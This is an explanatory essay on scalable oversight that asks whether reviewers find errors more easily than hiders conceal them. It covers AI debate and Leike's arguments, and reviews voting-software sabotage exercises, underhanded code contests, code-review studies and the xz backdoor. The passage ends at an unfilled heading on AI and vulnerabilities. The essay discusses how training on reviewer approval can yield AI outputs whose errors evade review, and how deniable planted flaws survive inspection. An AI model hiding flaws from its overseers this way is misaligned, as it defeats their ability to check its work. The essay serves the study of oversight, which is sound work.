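# Is finding errors easier than hiding them? The empirical evidence

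## What does it mean to say that errors are easier to find than to hide?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Several proposals give the checking to a critic, often another AI system. These proposals depend on the critic being able to expose a flaw more easily than an opponent can conceal one. Researchers can start testing this assumption without advanced AI. Auditors, journal referees, programmers and mathematicians have long searched each other's work for errors, sometimes when someone was trying to fool them, and researchers have measured how well they do.

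A builder renovating a bathroom skips the waterproof layer behind the tiles to save a day's work. An inspector checks the job. The homeowner, who knows little about building, hears the inspector's worries and the builder's reassurances. In this example, the builder is the hider, the person or system that puts an error into a piece of work and wants it to go unnoticed. The inspector is the finder, who searches the work for errors, and the homeowner is the judge, who decides whether the work contains an error.

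The claim is that when hider and finder have comparable skill, time and information, the finder usually convinces the judge, correctly, that the error is there. These conditions matter because a master builder may well fool an apprentice inspector, and even a poor builder can fool an inspector who stays only ten minutes. Information is never quite equal, since the builder knows what is behind the tiles. The claim is also comparative, so errors could be very hard to find and still be harder to hide.

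### Where AI oversight relies on the claim

The best-known statement of this idea comes from work on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the scheme's usefulness on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win debates does best by telling the truth, because its opponent can win by refuting a lie. They did not say they had proved the claim, and wrote that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. They added that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute.

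The evidence in "AI safety via debate" comes from a toy experiment. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge program that could see nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When shown six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name one false digit at the start, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the same rule change cut the honest program's wins from 85.2% to 59.7%. Honesty therefore had an advantage in this game, but its size depended heavily on the rules. The game also made lies easier to expose, because neither program could fake a pixel.

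Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. He notes that most computer scientists believe some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. He also gives everyday examples, such as spectators who can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in and shoppers who can compare phones they could never build. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The essay also lists exceptions, including that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and that buyers of nutritional supplements would need a laboratory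 to know what is in them.

This claim is related to the claim about lying but differs from it. Leike's examples mostly compare making something good with recognising that it is good, but a hider doesn't have to make anything good. The builder who leaves out the waterproofing does less work than an honest builder, and only has to produce a bathroom that passes for a sound one. Likewise, two review committees can agree about a paper while both miss the same flaw in it. In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

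Leike warned that inputs built by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain kind of tampering will miss it. By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall, but *Alignment is not solved* (2026) concedes that oversight still relies on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. It also reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success, after much of a year's research on them.

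Programmers had produced a counterexample long before either argument. *Underhanded C Contest* (Schneier, 2005) described a competition to write clear, readable code that does something malicious and still passes inspection by other programmers. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) cited such competitions as demonstrations that malicious code can look benign to a human reviewer. They refute the claim that the finder always succeeds, but they are little evidence against the claim that the finder usually does, because a contest that displays its best disguises does not measure how many ordinary ones would fail.

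### Noticing, demonstrating, being believed

Finding an error takes several steps, and someone can succeed at one and fail at the next. A home inspector, for example, first has to notice that something seems wrong with a wall. Then the inspector has to demonstrate the problem, ideally with a witness, which is concrete evidence that others can easily check, such as a reading on a moisture meter or, for a program, an input on which it fails. Finally, the homeowner has to believe the inspector over the builder.

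AI systems, like people, can notice an error without being able to demonstrate it. CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter on the scheme, uses the term "discrimination-critique gap" for how far a model's ability to say what is wrong with a poor answer falls short of its ability to recognise one. Leike reported that the gap OpenAI measured was surprisingly small but did not shrink as models grew. Irving and colleagues drew the same distinction when they considered letting each debater see the other's internal computations. They expected this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, but did not promise that it would make them easy to refute.

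A good witness lets a judge confirm an error with much less work than it took to find. The finder may spend a month looking for the input that crashes a program, and the judge then needs a minute to run it. Many flaws have no such witness. If a study measured the wrong thing, or treated five related pieces of evidence as independent, the critic can only offer an argument, which the author can dispute. Sound work also rarely has a witness that can be checked quickly, so when an inspector finds no errors, there may still be some that the inspector missed.

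A judge can reject even a correct and well-explained objection. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They also imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters would have to narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge could check without understanding most of the words in it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and left open whether people are good enough judges.

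The success rates of the separate steps multiply. Suppose a finder notices 80% of the errors, can demonstrate 75% of those, and persuades the judge of 90% of the errors demonstrated. The judge then accepts 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9, or 54%, of the errors present. A study that measured only whether the finder noticed the errors would report 80%, and one that measured only the judge's verdicts would not show which step had failed.

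### Honest errors, planted errors and errors nobody caught

The builder might simply have forgotten the waterproof layer. That would be an honest error, one that its author did not intend and does not know about. A planted error is one that an adversary or an experimenter put in on purpose. Both errors cause the same leak for the homeowner, but they are different tests of a finder, because an honest error lies wherever the author slipped, while an adversary thinks about where the inspector will look and puts the error somewhere else.

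Planted errors are not necessarily harder to catch than honest ones. An honest error has already slipped past its author, who may share the reviewer's blind spots. A planted error has to serve the hider's purpose, which limits where it can go. The difficulty also depends heavily on who planted the error. Researchers who seed a manuscript with mistakes to see what reviewers notice may want a realistic spread of mistakes and not particularly care whether any go unnoticed. Their results show how well reviewers catch mistakes of that kind, but are only weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch errors hidden by a determined opponent.

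The same distinction appears in discussions of AI. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on handing safety research over to AI systems, starts with the evaluation problems that arise when the systems are not working against their overseers. But training can blur this distinction. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems with no hidden agenda could still produce errors that reviewers tend to miss. When developers train a system on human approval, reviewers mark down the errors they catch, so the system learns to stop making those but not the ones they miss. The remaining errors cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. Nobody planted them, but the selection has somewhat the same effect as deliberate hiding. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some AI mistakes to look unlike human ones, which would make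 a reviewer's experience with human authors a less reliable guide.

An early reader of Leike's plan had made much the same objection in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, arguing that if you select for research that looks promising to reviewers, you also select for research that fools them. One reply was that it's very unclear how big this problem is, which still seems fair. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from that how many errors survive review because of it.

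Hiders in real cases had real motives, which is an advantage over experiments, but the record contains only the errors that somebody eventually caught. Suppose inspectors in a town have uncovered 40 missing waterproof layers. They found 80% of the defects if builders skipped 50 layers but only 10% if builders skipped 400, and the list of 40 would look the same either way. Those 40 were probably also more clumsily hidden than the rest, so they mislead about what a hidden defect looks like. Famous deceptions that lasted for decades bias the picture the other way, because people remember them for having lasted.

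### Detection rates and false alarms

Judging a finder's performance requires both the detection rate, which is the share of actual errors the finder reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound work the finder reports as flawed. An inspector who condemns every bathroom has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so the reports can't be used to tell which bathrooms are flawed.

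When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate finder can give a judge many more false alarms than real errors. If 10 of 1,000 items contain one error each, a finder that detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound items would, on average, report 8 real errors and 99 false alarms.

| | Reported as flawed | Passed as sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound items | 99 | 891 | 990 |
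| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are flawed, and a finder catches 80% of the flawed items but also wrongly reports 10% of the sound ones. It would make 8 correct reports and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its reports would be right. If 500 of the items were flawed, the same finder would make 400 correct reports and 50 false ones, and 89% would be right. An experiment that makes half its items flawed can therefore make a finder look far more useful than it would be where one item in a hundred is flawed. For half the reports to be right at the lower rate, the finder would have to cut false alarms from 10% of sound items to about 0.8%.

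The search is still useful, since an item that the finder passes has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed, down from 1%. Evidence that is easy to check helps even more. If the judge can ask for a failing input with every report, and sound programs have none, the judge can quickly dismiss the 99 false alarms. If the finder can offer only an opinion, the judge has to investigate all 107 reports or start ignoring them, which helps the hider.

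### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the claim uses errors that the experimenters already know about, because they cannot compute a detection rate without a full count of the errors. The hider needs enough skill to try and a reason to succeed, such as a prize or a payment for each error that goes undetected. The finder needs a comparable reason. A volunteer who skims a file may miss a flaw that the same person would have caught if paid, and the result then reflects effort more than hiding. The test must also include clean items, in a stated proportion, and the finder should not know which they are. Someone who knows that a file contains a flaw will keep looking until they find something, which few reviewers do in ordinary work.

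A report of the test also has to include how long each side had and what the finder could use, because small differences in set-up can decide the result. Leike asks whether code is still easier to check than to write when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, a prudent restriction if the code might be an attack. He suspects that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A finder who can run the program, see its history and question its author has a much easier task than one who has only a printout and an hour to read it.

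## What happened when programmers hid flaws on purpose and experts searched for them?

Two studies of voting software come close to a fair test. After the disputed US presidential election of 2000, many election officials turned to electronic voting machines that kept no paper ballots. Computer scientists worried that a dishonest programmer could rig such a machine without anyone who inspected the code noticing. At Rice University, students rigged a small voting program and then searched one another's versions. At the University of California, Berkeley, the programmer who wrote a voting program planted bugs in it and asked experts to look for them.

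### Hack-a-Vote

In an exercise published in 2004, Dan Wallach and colleagues at Rice gave a graduate class in computer security Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting machine they had written in about 2,000 lines of code. Working in pairs, the students first spent two weeks playing developers paid by a shady organisation to rig an election. They could plant any flaws they liked, provided they could explain how these might ruin or bias an election without anyone noticing.

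Each pair then had one week to audit the altered programs of two other pairs for security flaws, so two pairs examined each program. The instructors did not let them compare the code with the original. A standard tool that lists every difference between two files would have revealed the changes almost at once, but real auditors often can't make that comparison.

Because the same students did both jobs, hiders and auditors had roughly equal skill, which is hard to arrange with professionals. But the hiders had two weeks for one program, while the auditors had one week for two.

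Some of the planted flaws changed the vote count. Others let people vote without a valid PIN or vote several times, let someone work out who had cast which ballot, or shut machines down. A few pairs tried to evade testing as well as code review, so they made flaws that would stay inactive during a short trial election.

At least one of the two pairs of auditors found every planted flaw, which the instructors called a "hack", with one exception. The instructors also reported that "both groups found about two out of three hacks", which is ambiguous. It could mean that about two-thirds of the hacks were each caught by both pairs, while most of the others were caught by only one. The average pair would then have found about five hacks in six. Or it could mean that each pair found about two-thirds of the hacks it examined. The contrast with "at least one" in the same sentence favours the higher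 figure but doesn't settle the question.

All four auditors who looked for the remaining hack missed it. It could disable a voting terminal but did not change any votes, and the auditors may have been less alert to that sort of damage.

In several other cases auditors noticed a hack without working out what it did. In one, they spotted the odd code but not that it could make a candidate vanish from the final tally, although a mistake by the students who wrote the hack may have made it harder to analyse. Missing the effect matters less if an auditor can order the developers to rewrite any odd code than if the auditor has to convince a sceptical manufacturer that the code is harmful.

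The auditors had several advantages that they would lack in a real inspection:

- They had just spent two weeks inside the same program, so they remembered much of what the original looked like.
- The code was short, clean and well commented.
- The rules forbade drastic changes such as rewriting a major part of the program, which would have given the hiders more room.
- Every pair had planted flaws of its own and knew that the others had done the same.

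On the other hand, the auditors were students with other commitments that week, whereas professionals could have spent full working days on the audit. The class also had no unaltered programs to audit, so the results don't show how often the students would have raised a false alarm.

Wallach and colleagues were cautious about applying the result to real machines. One commercial voting machine, made by Diebold, had more than 50,000 lines of code, at least 25 times as many as Hack-a-Vote. One employee of a company that had reviewed the Diebold code estimated a 99.9% chance that malicious code in it would go undetected, but nobody had tested that estimate.

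Wallach kept using the exercise in later classes. In *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a Rice University press release, he said that students "will often, but not always, find the hacks", much as they had in the first run. He also thought that the certification process for real machines would probably do worse than the students.

### The Pvote review

Yee's dissertation describes an expert review of Pvote, a voting program that Ka-Ping Yee wrote as a doctoral student and tried to make as secure and as easy to verify as possible. Yee and David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist, organised the review in 2007. For one part of it, they planted three bugs, one meant to be easy to find, one medium and one hard. All three were in the same 100 lines, and the reviewers knew which lines.

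The reviewers spent a combined total of roughly 20 hours on this search, or about 12 minutes per line, and nobody found the hard bug. At that pace, one person would need 10,000 hours, or around five years of full-time work, to review a program of 50,000 lines.

The reviewers also had a lot of help. In 2013 Wagner reconstructed one of the altered programs and put it online for anyone who wanted to try reviewing it, and Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints the invitation. According to Wagner, the original reviewers knew that the marked lines contained at least one bug, and they had an outline of the program's design and a document arguing in detail that the unaltered version was secure. They could also question the program's authors during the review.

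Yee wanted to imitate an insider attack, so the reviewers were told to treat the authors as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the authors promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could in principle check for themselves, such as what a command in the programming language does. An actual saboteur would make no such promise. Yee and Wagner also had to fit the bugs into code that Yee had designed to be easy to check. Wagner pointed out that this was quite different from a contest in which someone designs a whole program to hide a flaw.

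The flaw in Wagner's online version would not have been easy to find by running the program. Before an election, officials commonly cast a few test ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check that the machine counts them correctly. Wagner and Yee deliberately chose a bug that this kind of test would not reveal.

The hard bug is therefore good evidence that a flaw can survive a careful search by capable people, even when the program is short and clear and the right lines are marked. But the review is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Yee and Wagner chose how many hard bugs to include. The experts found at most two of the three bugs, and if all three had been hard, they might have found none.

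The experts spent roughly 90 hours on the whole review and found no bugs in Pvote's original code. There may have been none, but these reviewers had also missed a bug when they knew where to look, so they could well have missed an equally subtle mistake by Yee in the unmarked code.

Suppose someone thinks before a review that a program has a 20% chance of containing one subtle bug. If reviewers who catch 90% of such bugs find none, that chance falls to about 2%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to about 15%. Planted bugs give a rough idea of what share reviewers catch, and without them a clean report is hard to interpret.

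Students at Rice found nearly everything, while experts at Berkeley missed a bug despite having more guidance. The most likely explanation is that the hiders differed more than the finders did. Most of the Rice hiders were probably new to sabotage, whereas Yee knew Pvote better than anyone and meant one of the bugs to be hard to find. The studies are too small and differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. If it is right, the students' high detection rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers would do against a skilled insider.

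### Contests in writing deceptive code

The hiders at Rice and Berkeley altered programs that had originally been written in good faith. In underhanded programming contests, entrants write the whole program and can design all of it to hide the flaw. The earliest such contest Wheeler found was the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004. Its organiser, Daniel Horn, asked for programs that appeared to count votes correctly but did not. Some entries miscounted only on election day, so a test on any other date would not have revealed the flaw.

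Horn's contest inspired Scott Craver, a professor of information security at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. Contestants write in C, a programming language that gives them close control of the computer's memory and therefore many ways to make mistakes. Craver set a new task each time. One year, contestants had to give themselves secret access to other people's accounts on a social network, and another year they had to tip off users whom the government was watching.

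In the 2015 task, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each warhead is real. Neither country will let the inspectors see a full radiation scan, because it would reveal how the weapon works. Instead, the countries agree to use a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and answers only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a program that worked correctly in normal use but answered "yes" to a fake warhead under conditions that a cheating country could create.

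*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains that judges gave more points to short, readable programs, because a bug is harder to hide in them. They also preferred triggers that a cheat could easily arrange but that rarely occurred by accident. Contestants had three months to enter. They explained their bugs in a separate file, so the judges could first read each program without knowing the trick. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that sponsored the task, then considered how the entries might fare in an actual inspection.

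The winning program, by Linus Åkesson, was only about 60 lines long. It had one small inconsistency between two of its files and was otherwise an ordinary, sensible solution. Craver wrote that readers who missed the inconsistency would find nothing else suspicious in the code.

Many of the other entries, more than 40 in all, were less convincing. About a third of them relied on the same quirk of computer arithmetic, and most of those did not make the short list. Some assumed that the cheating country could tamper with the program's input. Others needed contrived conditions, or left out a safety check that an experienced programmer would look for immediately. Craver described one runner-up as "very complex and ultimately suspicious". Even with months to prepare and complete control of the program, many entrants produced disguises that a careful reader would probably question.

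We can't calculate a detection rate from these results because the judges ranked the entries without reporting how many flaws they had found before opening the explanations. They also knew that every program contained a flaw, whereas ordinary reviewers don't know whether there is one to find. In a comment on Schneier's 2005 notice of the contest, one reader claimed to have gotten code that deliberately leaked a secret key through an employer's entire review process, to show managers that it could happen. The story is hard to check, but it describes a situation that no contest tests.

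The published entries are also mostly the best ones. Craver's website shows the winners, the runners-up and a few others. Wheeler asked for the full set but had not received it when he published his analysis.

Stories of baffled judges can also mislead. In the Underhanded C Contest's *Review of the 2014 Challenge* (2014), the judge recalls staring at a very short, readable entry and failing to find the bug. The bug was in a part of the program that the contestant had left out and only described in a comment. A reviewer who insisted on seeing the whole program would have had a much better chance of finding it.

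The judge had a similar experience the year before, when some contestants gave no hints about their bugs. In *The 2013 Challenge* (2013), the Underhanded C Contest's review of that year's entries, the judge wrote that one entry "still has me confused", but then explained how it worked.

Craver still considered code review worthwhile. The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* answers a question about open-source software by saying that the contest shows "we need more code review, not less".

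Wheeler tried to measure how well simple defences would have worked against the older vote-counting programs. He collected 40 entries from the Obfuscated V Contest and chose five countermeasures, including compiler warnings, a ban on easily confused characters and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. At least one of the five caught 30 of the entries. The compiler should have caught one more but missed it because of a defect. Wheeler judged that another six would look suspicious to a human reader, which left three that were neither caught nor suspicious.

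That is encouraging for finders, but 75% is a generous estimate. Wheeler acknowledges that he picked the countermeasures after studying the entries, and he worked out what the memory tool would catch without running it on every program. He also did not report how often the five measures would flag honest code, and frequent false alarms could be a serious problem in practice. He cites a critic who found that far too few of the warnings from one well-known set of rules for safe C programming pointed to real faults.

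The sample also lacks Wheeler's own harder entries. He entered the contest several times in each category, but the judges kept only his first and easiest entry in each. The rest are lost, so nobody knows whether the countermeasures would have caught them.

Wheeler also found that Horn's published explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete for four entries. He took this as a sign that a malicious flaw can be hard to locate even for someone who knows it is there and has a hint. Only one of the four cases really supports that, because its explanation pointed to a real oddity in the code that was not what caused the miscount. In two others, the published record was missing part of the attack, and in the fourth the explanation was merely badly worded.

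Wheeler found the hidden flaws easier to spot as he read more entries. He suspected that practice had helped and suggested training reviewers on examples. But he had also read the entries roughly from hardest to easiest, which could explain the improvement by itself.

The developers of Solidity, a language for writing contracts that run on a blockchain, used entries to an underhanded contest to find weak points in the language. They added warnings and changed some of its features. A contest can therefore make its best tricks less useful, at least where tools can recognise them.

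Other contests suggest limits to this. Many winners of an underhanded cryptography contest exploited technical weaknesses in the encryption methods, and Wheeler concluded that only specialists could review such code properly. A contest for Rust, a newer language, apparently drew no entries. It may be hard to hide flaws in Rust, or people may not have been interested.

### Flaws that look like honest mistakes

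The Underhanded C Contest's judges gave extra points for a bug that its author could plausibly explain as an innocent mistake if it was found. Craver (2014), in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, called this "particularly crucial" for that year's task, in which contestants played programmers secretly warning people under government surveillance. A programmer caught doing that on purpose would be in serious trouble.

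Deniability protects the hider after someone finds the flaw. A builder who claims to have forgotten the waterproof layer has to repair the bathroom but may keep the homeowner's trust, because the inspector has proved that the work is faulty but can't prove that the fault was deliberate.

Some of the 2014 contestants simply made a deliberate typing mistake in a useful place. A reviewer could well catch such a mistake but would struggle to prove that it was deliberate. One 2013 entry had the opposite weakness, because it used a feature of C so obscure that nobody who noticed the line could believe it was there by accident. The 2013 winner, Alex Olson, avoided both problems in 54 lines of code. The judge praised the flaw as well hidden and plausibly deniable, and liked that it was in code meant to check whether accounts were valid.

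A saboteur who can pass off a planted flaw as carelessness may also get more chances. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted flaws. A saboteur who is fired at the first discovery has a 20% chance of getting a flaw through on the first try. If reviewers treat every discovery as an honest mistake, the saboteur can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 67%. In practice, colleagues would probably become suspicious of someone who kept making mistakes useful to a saboteur, but only if they kept track of who made each one.

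Deniability can make a flaw easier to find, though. To look like an honest mistake, a flaw has to resemble the mistakes programmers really make, and programmers already have tools for catching those. Of the 40 vote-counting programs Wheeler examined, 25 depended on one of five familiar kinds of problem. Many of the flaws were common slips, so ordinary compiler warnings were useful against deliberate sabotage. A hider can avoid the familiar slips, but the flaw may then be harder to pass off as an accident.

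When a saboteur convinces people that a flaw was an honest error, it also enters the historical record as one. Counts of known sabotage therefore miss some of the flaws that finders caught, as well as all the ones they didn't.

Wheeler recounts that in 2003 an attacker tried to slip a flaw of this kind into a real target, the widely used operating system Linux. The key line differed by one character from a harmless one, and a hurried reader could easily have taken it for routine error checking. The change came to light because it had bypassed the project's normal approval process, so nobody knows whether a reviewer would have noticed the extra power it gave the attacker.

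## How many flaws does ordinary code review catch?

The experts who reviewed Pvote knew that its author had planted a bug, and they knew which 100 lines to search. Programmers who review each other's work usually have neither clue. In ordinary code review, at least one colleague reads a proposed change to a program before it is added. The colleague can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve the change as it stands. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) contrasts this with formal inspection, an older practice in which a separate team examined the code and listed its defects. Modern review is quicker and less formal. Teams also use it to share knowledge and discuss how to solve problems, so reviewers are rarely thinking only about flaws.

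Much of the research concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. In the studies of reviewers below, most of the vulnerabilities were honest errors or errors that experimenters planted to resemble them. The results therefore give a baseline for how many flaws reviewers miss when nobody is trying to outwit them.

### Experiments with hired and volunteer reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. The dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, which also covers the experiment, reports that the reviewers were not very effective overall and differed widely. Neither experience nor education correlated with how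 well they did. But with only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from experience.

Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Thompson gives the correlation as 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some reviewers may therefore have found more flaws partly because they were more willing to report suspicions.

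Those 30 developers knew they were looking for security flaws. Reviewers at work often focus on other things, and Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how much that matters. They asked 146 volunteers, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The instructions did not mention security, but the code each participant reviewed had a vulnerability because it failed to check what users typed in.

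For 80 of the participants, the program put the user's text straight into a database command, which would let an attacker add their own commands. This is SQL injection, a flaw many programmers know by name. For the other 66, the program did not check that the number of vacation days an employee wanted to buy was positive. An employee who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

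In the first review, 52 of the 80 (65%) caught the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) caught the missing check on the number of days. Overall, 45% of the participants found the flaw in the code they reviewed.

More people missed the flaw that is arguably simpler. Anyone who asks what the vacation form does with a negative number will see it, even without knowing anything about databases. But reviewers could recognise SQL injection from examples they had seen before, whereas they had to imagine for themselves how someone might misuse the form.

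Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the remaining 28, 13 found the SQL injection, and 7 of the remaining 52 found the missing check, which raised the detection rates to 81% and 32%. The other 60 participants, 41% of the total, still didn't find the vulnerability in the 140 lines of code after being told there was one.

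The participants may not have tried very hard, since the only reward was a $5 donation to charity for each completed review. To check for this, the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug unrelated to security. About half of the participants found it, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the misses, although people might read more closely if they had to rely on the code themselves.

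Participants also had extra time on the second look, so the warning may not explain the whole improvement. A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. It gave 150 participants a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities. The program could write users' private details into an error log, and it protected passwords with an outdated method.

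One group received no special instructions. The researchers asked everyone else to look for security problems and also gave some of them a checklist. One checklist had 22 items and the other had seven, all relevant to this change. Both included items that pointed towards the two flaws.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
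| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to look for security problems made a very large difference, and adding checklists didn't significantly improve on that. The only person who caught the log flaw without prompting worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake.

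Even so, more than half of the people who were looking for security problems missed the log flaw. Some said they had overlooked it, and others said they lacked the knowledge. Asking reviewers to think about security can't help those who don't know that a password method is outdated. By contrast, two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were preparing it each found both flaws.

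Neither experiment included sound code, so they don't show how many false alarms the reminder would cause if a company added it to every review.

Ordinary reviewers do seem to need reminding to consider security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners about what they focus on in a review, and only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. The detection rates of 3% and 21% in the group without instructions fit the unprompted answers better than the prompted ones.

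A project can also use more reviewers. If each one independently had a 21% chance of catching the missing check on vacation days, three reviewers would catch it about half the time and ten would catch it about 91% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because reviewers have often learned from the same examples and may all overlook the same thing.

### What reviewers missed in Chromium OS

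Experiments like these use short pieces of unfamiliar code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) instead examines real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. It compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a vulnerability with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one.

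The researchers collected the two groups separately, so 58% is not the share of vulnerabilities caught in review. They found the successes by searching review comments for security-related words, and the failures by tracing vulnerabilities that the project later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. Neither group includes vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

The comparison is more useful for showing which flaws reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource, such as memory, after use. But they caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input, the category that includes both flaws in the vacation program. They caught 8 of 66 access control faults, and 3 of 65 cases in which a program kept using a resource after releasing it.

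Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers do well when a few lines are enough to reveal the flaw, but badly when they would have to run the program or understand a larger part of it. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers looked for flaws that reviewers had caught by searching for 105 keywords, and reviewers probably use those words more often for some kinds of flaw than for others.

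Reviewers were also more likely to miss a vulnerability when a change affected many folders of code. They were more likely to catch one when the review took longer or when they had often reviewed the same file before. The odds of catching a vulnerability were about 4.5 times as high in changes meant to fix a bug, perhaps because people were already suspicious of that code.

People who had reviewed more changes overall were less likely to catch a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers may grow tired or have less time for each change. Another possible explanation is that reviewing for other purposes doesn't teach people much about security.

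In the Chromium OS data, the number of reviewers made no significant difference. Programmers often cite "Linus's law", the idea that if enough people look at the code, any bug will be obvious to someone. The data don't support this, but they don't refute it either, because a team may assign more reviewers to the changes that are hardest to check.

Review still seems to help. In a large sample of projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and collaborate on code, Thompson found that projects with fewer unreviewed changes tended to have fewer reported security bugs. Introducing review also seemed to reduce security reports in projects that already had many of them. Reports are an imperfect measure, since their number also depends on how hard people look for bugs, but these results are consistent with reviewers stopping a worthwhile share of flaws.

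### How long the missed flaws survive

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long more than 5,000 vulnerabilities that got past review remained in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and the web browsers Firefox and Chromium.

Nobody had recorded when most of the vulnerabilities first appeared, so the researchers estimated the dates from the project's history of the lines that each repair changed. An estimate can be wrong by years for a single vulnerability, but many of the errors cancel out in an average. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, the method overestimated the average lifetime by about four months.

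The vulnerabilities had lasted about four years on average, and half had lasted roughly three years or more. The average was about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In tcpdump, a tool for examining network traffic, it was almost nine. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and many people depend on it.

Within a project, the type of vulnerability made no significant difference to how long it lasted. But in Chromium OS, the type seemed to matter a great deal to whether reviewers caught a flaw. People who find old vulnerabilities often use tools or run the program, so flaws that are hard for a reviewer to see may not be especially hard for them to find.

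The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, as we would expect if every remaining flaw had the same chance of being found each year, regardless of its age. With an average lifetime of four years, that chance would be about 22% a year, and about 8% of flaws would last more than ten years.

The true average is probably longer, because the researchers could only include vulnerabilities that someone eventually fixed.

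### The xz backdoor

One of the best-known cases of deliberate sabotage in open-source software involved xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became a maintainer, able to approve changes and publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have let whoever held the right digital key take control of many Linux machines over the internet.

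Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the xz project, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to xz and described the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then, the backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux systems rather than the stable versions that most servers run.

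Five weeks is much less than four years, but Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor. The backdoor slowed logins, which its author presumably didn't want, and Freund was measuring performance closely enough to notice. If logins had stayed fast, the backdoor could well have spread to the stable versions, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted there.

The case is little evidence of how well reviewers catch sabotage, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and could publish a release without convincing a sceptical colleague. But it does show that people may be able to find a planted flaw without reading the code, so whoever plants one has to hide it from the program's users as well as its reviewers.

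### AI systems and old vulnerabilities

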